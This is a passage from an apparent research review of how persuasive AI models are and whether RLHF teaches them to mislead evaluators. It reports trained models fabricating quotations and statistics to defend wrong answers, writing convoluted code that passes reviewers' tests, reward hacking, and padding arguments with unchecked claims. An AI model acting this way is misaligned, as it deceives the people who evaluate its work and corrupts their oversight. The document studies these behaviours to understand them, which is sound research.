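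Comparisons between individual models are more informative. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for xAI's Grok 3, although outside estimates put their compute at roughly five and twelve times that of GPT-4o. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by only 8.62 points. The researchers also compared the two GPT-4o versions directly and found a difference of 3.50 points, while the trend across all models implies a gain of just 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. The comparison assumes that the two versions differ only in post-training, which people outside OpenAI cannot confirm.

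### What a logarithmic law means

The conversation results roughly follow a logarithmic law. If P is the persuasive effect and C is compute, then

P = a + b log₁₀ C

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase, here 1.59 points. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 1.59 points, or about 0.18 per extra unit. Going from 10 units to 100 also adds 1.59 points, but these now cost 90 units, so each extra unit adds about 0.018. This is what people usually mean when they say that returns diminish.

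Nobody cares about compute for its own sake, however, and the question here concerns capability. Suppose that capability K also grows with the logarithm of compute:

K = c + d log₁₀ C

Substituting for the logarithm gives

P = a + (b/d)(K − c)

Persuasiveness then rises linearly with capability, because both get harder to improve at the same rate. Returns also need not diminish over time. If developers quadruple compute every year, to take a hypothetical rate, the law implies a steady gain of about one point a year.

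Whether returns diminish with capability therefore depends on how one measures capability, which has no natural unit. Test scores can rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute until the test has no harder questions left. If one instead measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, it may double repeatedly, and a steady gain in persuasiveness per doubling would again look like diminishing returns.

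Hackenburg and colleagues fitted several curves to the single-message data. The best-fitting curve flattens even when compute or size is on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that returns diminish faster than a logarithmic law predicts. Extrapolating this curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would persuade less than 1 point better than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points better. If the extrapolation holds, persuasiveness would eventually level off even if capability kept growing with the logarithm of size.

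But the data do not show which curve is right. A power law, which does not level off, was only slightly worse at predicting the results for left-out models, and it implies a gain of perhaps 5 points over the same range. The results also come from short messages written by models not trained to persuade.

### Training a model to persuade

For the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive without making them bigger. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second used a reward model like the one in RLHF, except that it predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind instead of how highly people would rate it. They built it from GPT-4o, using 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at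 least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points to the open models' effect, from a baseline of 7.3. Imitation made no significant difference. The team's 2025 preprint reports that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the trend for open models, a gain of 3 points would otherwise take more than forty times the compute. However, the reward model choosing the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

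The reward model only filtered replies, without changing the persuading model's knowledge or skill. RLHF applies a similar pressure during training, so a developer could make a system considerably more persuasive without widening the capability gap, at least as measured by performance on other tasks.

The same filtering added only 0.63 points on average to the developers' own models, from a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from. This result is loosely relevant to the second claim, that adding persuasion benefits a stronger agent more, because the filtering benefited the stronger models less. An instruction to argue from facts, by contrast, helped the two most persuasive models more than it helped the older GPT-4o. Neither comparison held the quality of the arguments fixed, so the results don't establish whether the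 claim is true.

### More claims, more false ones

That instruction, one of eight the researchers compared, told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some established techniques did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values. Tailoring arguments to the individual participant added only 0.43 points on average.

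The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions, and 75% among the developers' models.

The number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Replies chosen by the reward model contained 1.15 more claims per conversation than the open models' usual replies. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so other features of a fact-filled argument may matter too.

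When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. A participant can't look up that many claims in nine minutes. Part of the model's advantage over the participant may therefore come from time and knowledge rather than better reasoning.

The researchers used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 of the claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. However, changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

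| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute, identical post-training | +1.83 | Higher |
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate instead of to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

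With identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Models became more persuasive but less accurate when the researchers changed the instructions or selected for persuasion, and when OpenAI changed its post-training. For example, instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts reduced its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Among the developers' own models, larger ones were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

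The last row of the table is for a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the researchers explicitly told to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all conditions, the number of false claims also did not predict persuasiveness after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They read this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of making many claims and are not themselves what persuades people.

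The fabrication test was mild, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. It cannot show what a model would gain by inventing most of its evidence, as the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues often did. The by-product reading is not very reassuring either. If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, listeners are not penalising falsehood, and an agent rewarded for persuasion has no reason to check what it says.

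Combining the most effective model, instruction, tailoring and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In these conversations, the model made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in the average condition, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation compared with about one. The preprint gives the same estimates for the effect of scale, but some other figures differ slightly, such as 26.5 points instead of 26.1.

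### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, most of them newer, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They compared how many people supported a policy after talking to a model with how many supported it without talking to one.

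In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations with four models increased support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5 points. The models also had a larger effect on views about the minimum wage than an advert had in an earlier study. Older models had done no better than adverts, and Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to recent gains in general capability.

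Their data fit that explanation but do not establish it. A seven-turn conversation gives a model far more time than a short video has, and the newer models differ from the older ones in post-training as well as capability. Among the newer models, persuasiveness also does not clearly increase with capability. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although xAI reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge.

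Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction to argue from facts. In the first experiment, it made little difference to three of the models and reduced the effect of the fourth, GPT-4.1, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Supplying more facts evidently does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools older studies of models from the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations and reports no significant differences in persuasiveness between them. With only three to five studies in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference.

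### Why size is a poor measure of the gap

The capability gap depends on the evaluator as well as the agent, and these experiments varied only the agent. A model with ten times the parameters may be much further ahead of a participant who knows little about the subject than of one who knows it well. In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the benefit of model size was larger for veterans' healthcare than for affirmative action. This may be because people know less about veterans' healthcare and have weaker opinions on it, which would point to a gap in knowledge. But the experiment was not designed to test this, and ten issues are too few to tell.

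Size is also an unreliable measure of the agent's capability. Llama 3 8B is smaller than Qwen1.5 14B but took about twice as much compute to train. Models trained with the same compute can still differ in their training data and post-training, and outsiders can only guess the sizes of most commercial models. Even exact sizes would not separate an agent's skill from its knowledge, or reflect any advantage it has in time or access to information.

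Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness will probably grow more through post-training and instructions than through larger models. This seems right, but it does not show that capability matters little. If the newer GPT-4o argues better because OpenAI taught it to find relevant facts and answer objections, its capability grew while its size stayed the same. If OpenAI instead taught it to make more claims with less care, the gap in skill may not have changed. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to measure how well each version can do the task as well as how many people it persuades.

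### A changed opinion is not an accepted answer

Questions such as whether the US should abolish the electoral college have no answer key, so neither experiment can measure a false-acceptance rate or the share of approval that comes from wrong answers. A shift towards a position may even be an improvement, if the participant learned something true and relevant.

People in the comparison group read no argument or had no persuasive conversation, so the measured effect includes everything the model contributed, from useful facts to misleading ones. The payoff from persuasion is narrower because it excludes anything that improves the work itself.

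How much a small shift in opinion affects approval also depends on how close the evaluator already was to her threshold for approving. Suppose a reviewer accepts any program that she is at least 80% sure is correct. A comment that makes her 6 percentage points more confident changes her verdict if she was at 76%, but not if she was at 60% or 90%. An average shift of 6 points could therefore change most verdicts or almost none.

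Political opinions could be easier or harder to change than verdicts on work. A reviewer looks for faults and can run a test, while someone discussing immigration in a paid survey has little reason to check anything. But many people have firm political views and no prior opinion about an unfamiliar piece of code. Wen and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using tasks with known answers.

The fact-checked claims in the conversation experiments come closest to such tasks, because each claim is true or false. The researchers rated the claims but did not ask participants which ones they believed. If they had, they could have calculated how often people accepted false claims and whether that rate rose with model size.

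## AI against expert human persuaders, and what listeners can detect

If skilled people already persuade about as well as anyone could, the payoff from persuasion should stop growing once AI reaches their level. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make an argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its effects on society to take decades, and reject the usual idea of a superintelligence.

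### The claim that people are near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people in domains like chess, where speed matters. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because outcomes depend partly on chance. They think human performance in these areas is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

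The idea of irreducible error fits forecasting better than persuasion. A persuader's limit must be how far any words could move the listener, which is much harder to estimate than the error of a forecast.

The condition about self-interest also narrows the claim considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some earlier tests only asked people whether they believed a statement, which required no sacrifice. Other tests asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. In their view, neither kind of test shows much about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

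*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, calls the prediction baseless. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. It also cites reports linking chatbots to suicides. But listeners give up nothing by losing a debate, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their self-interest. The suicides are far more serious, but the reports don't compare chatbots with human persuaders.

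We have some independent reason to doubt that professionals are near a limit. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* measured the effects of 172 political messages and asked 1,524 practitioners to predict them. The practitioners, including highly experienced ones, did barely better than chance. People who can't tell which messages work probably have room to improve. But if most messages work about equally well, nobody could gain much by choosing better ones.

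### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested AI against skilled human persuaders. They included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

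The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 scaling experiments. For each human group, the table gives the group's effect in percentage points, relative to a chat with an AI model about a neutral topic, and the AI models' lead over the group.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
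|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These leads use the AI models' average across three experiments. Within the first experiment alone, they led the debaters by 6.0 points.

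Four of the debaters were world champions. As a group, the debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice and did an average of eight hours of paid research. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that no individual in any group matched the AI average. The best person moved opinion by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments.

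Forty-three debaters then returned for coaching. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. After coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, the largest effect of any human group. But their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

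AI also got more people to change sides. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

### What remains of the ceiling claim

These results indicate that trained people working alone are not near the limit of how much a text conversation can change someone's opinion. However, the first three experiments do not test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because changing an opinion about policy requires no sacrifice from the listener.

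In the fourth experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

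The size of that advantage is uncertain. The 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be well above or below three. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which the AI also led, but by 10.8 pence instead of 14.7.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is only very slightly against a person's financial interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests with £20 at stake, so they could consistently discount this one. The part of their claim that matters most for safety is about persuading people to do something that would seriously harm them. This study did not test that, for good ethical reasons.

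The experiments also left out the conditions in which Narayanan and Kapoor thought people would do best. The debaters voted together on which issues to use, but each argued alone. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from pasting in AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a file of prepared arguments might have done much better. Canvassers were probably also less persuasive by text, without their voice and presence. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face, but cite earlier studies in which video added little to political messages.

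### How much the agent may say

The elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI models averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write short messages and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

When the AI models had to write at the same length and speed as the coached debaters, their lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

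Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the fraction of the planned conversations already collected, the new target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the debaters averaged 50 words and a model had averaged 56 halfway through, its next target would be 44. This made the average length match, though individual messages could still be much longer or shorter. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the result does not show which matters more. The distinction matters for evaluation because a reviewer reading a finished submission sees its length but usually not how fast the agent wrote it.

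Hackenburg and colleagues think longer messages helped because they contained more facts. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. The limits also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each, roughly twice the drop in ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

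Across 13 groups of conversations, human and AI, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect on opinion (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

An R² that high is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only 13 points and averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the noise. One comparison also fits the explanation badly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five after coaching. The limited AI models made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters must have made up the difference in another way, perhaps by choosing better claims or responding more closely to what the listener had written. The number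 of claims probably explains much of the AI models' advantage, but it can't be the only thing that persuades people.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The data do not show which explanation is right, but an evaluator should care. If listeners respond to the number of arguments alone, an agent can manipulate them by padding a weak case. If a long list helps them find a relevant fact, its effect may be legitimate.

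These results suggest that the ceiling claim's mistake was to leave text persuasion out of the exception Narayanan and Kapoor made for domains where speed gives machines an advantage. At human length and speed, the AI models showed no advantage over the best human group. This could mean that people are near a limit for that format, or that these models happened to be about as good as champion debaters and later ones will be better. Only repeating the limited condition with stronger models could distinguish these explanations.

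For an agent seeking approval, the payoff from a wider capability gap therefore depends partly on how much developers let it write in support of its own work. A strict limit would also cut honest explanations that would have saved good work from rejection, and it would do nothing about persuasion inside the work itself, such as code that is hard to read. The researchers did not limit how much the AI wrote in the donation experiment, so their evidence that volume matters covers only opinions. In that experiment they also gave the AI a different instruction, to explain concretely what a donation achieves, partly because earlier work had found fact-heavy conversations less effective at getting people to take political action.

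### Listeners who know more

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether AI's lead over human persuaders depended on listeners' knowledge of the issue, measured before the conversation. The lead was 7.0 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th.

This is consistent with knowledge giving some protection against a more capable persuader, but the protection is modest. The AI models kept more than three quarters of their lead among better informed listeners. Only knowledge and the listener's initial opinion, out of 14 characteristics, reliably changed the lead. The AI models led by 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the position and by 3.7 among those who agreed more, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to increase their agreement.

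The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the result. For example, people who know more about an issue may also hold firmer views on it. The comparison also measures the AI models' lead over people, not the payoff from persuasion. If knowledge made human and AI persuaders less effective by the same amount, the lead would not change, even though both gained less from persuasion.

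A professional reviewer may also know far more than a survey participant at the 75th percentile. Extending the trend to an expert would be guesswork, because resistance could grow slowly with knowledge or appear suddenly once someone knows enough to recognise a false claim.

### False claims that listeners do not notice

After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The researchers compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that automated fact-checking had found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so there was almost no linear relationship between how often a persuader was wrong and whether the listener felt deceived.

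Inaccurate claims also seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Participants who heard more claims of either kind felt they had learned more, and the two kinds predicted persuasion about equally well. Across the 13 groups, the total number of claims predicted the effect better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims alone (R² = 0.75).

Errors by the automated checker would weaken any correlation, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 0.05. People may also notice a false claim without concluding that their partner lied, because an honest person can be mistaken. But the noise would have to be very large to hide a strong ability to detect falsehoods.

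Participants had little opportunity to check claims. A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims averages about one claim every 23 seconds, and the platform ended the conversation after four minutes of inactivity. The result may therefore reflect a lack of time more than a lack of ability, and it does not predict how well people would do with tools for checking claims.

The 2025 experiments had already suggested that listeners do not penalise falsehood, and the low correlation suggests that they barely notice it. But the researchers again did not ask participants which claims they believed, so the false-acceptance rate remains unknown. A single correlation also cannot show whether detection gets worse as the persuader becomes more capable.

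Listeners may become more cautious with experience even if they can't identify particular falsehoods. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* reports a quiz experiment in which participants paired with an AI persuader were persuaded less as the session went on. They may have learned to recognise its style, or the novelty of a fluent and confident partner may have worn off. People who rate a model's outputs for a living see far more of them, so they could become warier still. But general wariness leads people to reject true claims along with false ones, and a model in training can change its style.

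Using paid online participants is a more serious limitation for politics than for feedback training, because voters seldom spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's messages, while human raters are often paid to read a model's output. For feedback training, a more important difference is that raters are supposed to look for mistakes. These participants, like those in the 2025 experiments, only gave opinions on questions with no answer key.

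### Why fading matters little for approval

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 of them rated the policy positions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

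The AI models kept at least as large a share of their effect over time as people did. The researchers had some reason to expect the models' effect to fade faster, because long messages that arrive at once leave listeners little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last. Some of the models' effect lasted for months, which makes it unlikely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

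Such a decline would be a serious weakness for an election campaign, but it hardly matters to a myopic agent, or to any other agent whose reward depends on an immediate verdict. Once a rater approves an answer, training reinforces whatever earned the approval. If the rater has doubts a month later, they don't affect training unless the developers ask the rater again.

Developers could ask evaluators to rate the same work again after a delay. If approval won by persuasion fades faster than approval earned by good work, the second rating would be a better guide to quality than the first. The follow-up can't show whether it does fade faster, because its questions had no right answers, so there is no way to tell whether people who drifted back towards their old opinions were correcting a mistake or forgetting something true.

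## Training on feedback and the acceptance of wrong answers

When a task has an answer key, experimenters can count how many wrong answers people accept and see whether training on feedback raises the number. Wen and colleagues did this with paid evaluators on two tasks. Training the models led evaluators to accept far more wrong answers, while the models got little or no better at the tasks. Another team later checked the code and found that the question-answering models had almost no way to earn approval honestly, so the result supports a narrower conclusion than it first seemed to.

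### The models, the rewards and the evaluators

The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right one and the wrong one that had received the most votes from earlier readers. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each.

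The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters each. They first trained Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate correct programs, then applied RLHF to both.

The question-answering experiments used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments, collected in a study that gave judges no time limit. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two models and choose the better one.

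For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote an automatic reward that copied their reviewers' habit of running a few simple tests. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so it predicted approval less well than the reward did.

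The evaluators had good reasons to be careful. The researchers hired 45 people to judge answers and 20 to judge programs. After a trial round, they kept 35 and 10 respectively, dropping people who made too many mistakes, blindly agreed with the model or tested programs carelessly. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They rated their confidence that an output was right from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF.

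### Where the extra approval came from

The table gives the change in approval in percentage points, and the other two measures before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluator error | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
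| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

Training could have raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers just by removing obvious mistakes, so Wen and colleagues counted only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the question-answering task, each question had only one wrong option, so both versions of the model had chosen the same answer and only the argument differed. The rise of about 24 points is therefore close to a direct measurement of the payoff from persuasion. The programming comparison is less direct, because two wrong programs for the same problem can have quite different faults.

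The totals also reveal how much of the extra approval came from wrong answers. Let W be the fraction of all answers that are wrong and accepted, A the approval rate, E the evaluators' error rate and p the model's accuracy. Approval consists of accepted right answers plus W. Errors consist of rejected right answers plus W. Adding the two gives

A + E = p + 2W

The change in W is therefore half the change in A + E − p. With the general reward model, W rises by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. Nearly all the 9.4-point gain in approval came from accepting more wrong answers, while accepted right answers rose by only 0.1 points.

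For the other two settings, Wen and colleagues say that accuracy barely increased. If it did not change at all, wrong answers again account for essentially the whole gain in programming, and with the task-specific reward model, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8. Each figure is based on 250 questions and is uncertain by several points, but wrong answers appear to account for the gain in all three settings.

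The evaluators who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward chose between two options and were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If half of the model's answers were right, they accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, so their discernment was negative. The error rate has a sampling margin of at least 6 points either way, so they may have done only slightly worse than guessing. Still, the wary judge the theory assumes could always ignore the argument and flip a coin, and would then be wrong only about half the time. These evaluators did not discount what the model told them, and nobody had told them how often it was right or how it had been trained.

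Carelessness does not explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after its training. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The errors also weren't limited to a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

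### How the wrong answers got through

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong option with general remarks about publishers' costs. After training, it defended the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, including named economists and figures for national economic gains. An evaluator approved the answer, citing the statistics. The trained model also argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which exposed its error.

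On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its tidy structure let the reviewer find the fault quickly. The trained model's version passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the tests the reviewer wrote. It was more likely to win approval even though it was further from correct, so in this case at least, the model did not gain approval by partly improving its work.

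Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false-acceptance rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. The flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have caused most of the damage. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the correctness reward gave no incentive for better explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. More accurate answers gained little extra approval without a convincing argument, which suggests that honest persuasion would also have increased approval.

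The researchers then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

### The passages the models never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found that the reward models for question answering received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But a reader could easily take that list for shorthand, because it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it.

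The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o rated 88.6% of them insufficient in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set. In most cases, then, the model being trained could only guess and make its guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

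This changes the kind of capability gap in the experiment, because the evaluators had the whole passage and therefore more information than the model had during training. The model won approval by bluffing people who were better informed but short of time.

Chandna and colleagues first reran the setting with the general reward model and again found that reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. This required replacing Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prompts to have the model being trained reason before answering and to show the reward model which quotations really appeared in the passage. With all these changes, accuracy rose to about 70% and the reward hacking disappeared.

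They then removed the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The full passages therefore explain why the model learned to answer correctly, but either the newer model or the new prompts had already stopped its accuracy from falling. The critics' definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall as reward rises. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance would not count as reward hacking, even though it would also be gaining approval without doing better work.

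Wen and colleagues replied that flawed rewards were part of the design. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real evaluators, who cannot check every answer against a long text in a few minutes. Earlier studies of weak supervision had also given judges less information than their advisers had. They added that truncated inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted their models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it.

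The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model being trained. Human raters often approve work without reading everything it depends on, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. But the usual worry is about an agent that knows more than its judge, and a model that has read a tenth of the passage is not such an agent. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no way to answer.

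### What the dispute leaves standing

The approval model helps to explain why both sides are partly right. A reward model without access to the passage has very little discernment about answers that depend on it, so greater accuracy adds little reward, and an agent without access can hardly become more accurate. That left training with almost nothing to reward except better arguments. When the critics gave both the agent and the reward model access to the passage, training made the agent more accurate. The question-answering results therefore support the conclusion that training teaches persuasion when the agent can't do honest work or gets no reward for it.

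Wen and colleagues' question-answering model did become more accurate when they rewarded true correctness, which complicates this account. If they also shortened the passages in that run, the model could still improve by giving more correct answers, and what the reward model could not see may have mattered more than what the question-answering model could not.

In the rerun, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and recruited no evaluators, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. Nobody knows, therefore, whether people would accept fewer of the corrected model's wrong answers. Even if people still accepted 70% of them, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% would reduce accepted wrong answers from 35% to 21% of all answers.

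The programming result is harder to dismiss. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the model could write no more than 384 tokens, both of which might encourage dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the experiment. For most problems here, the model could have been rewarded for an honest solution, since a fully correct program would pass the two easiest tests. But such a program received no more reward than one that handled easy inputs and failed on hard ones, so training gave the model no incentive to do better.

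*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase from before training. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This supports the idea that feedback training can increase both ratings and misleading language. However, the researchers counted misleading phrases rather than checking which wrong answers people believed, so the study does not repeat the test of false acceptance.

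None of these experiments varied the capability gap between agent and evaluator, so they don't show whether the same pressure for approval affects a stronger model more. Most of the evidence on that question comes from studies with automatic judges.

### Do stronger models exploit a reward more?

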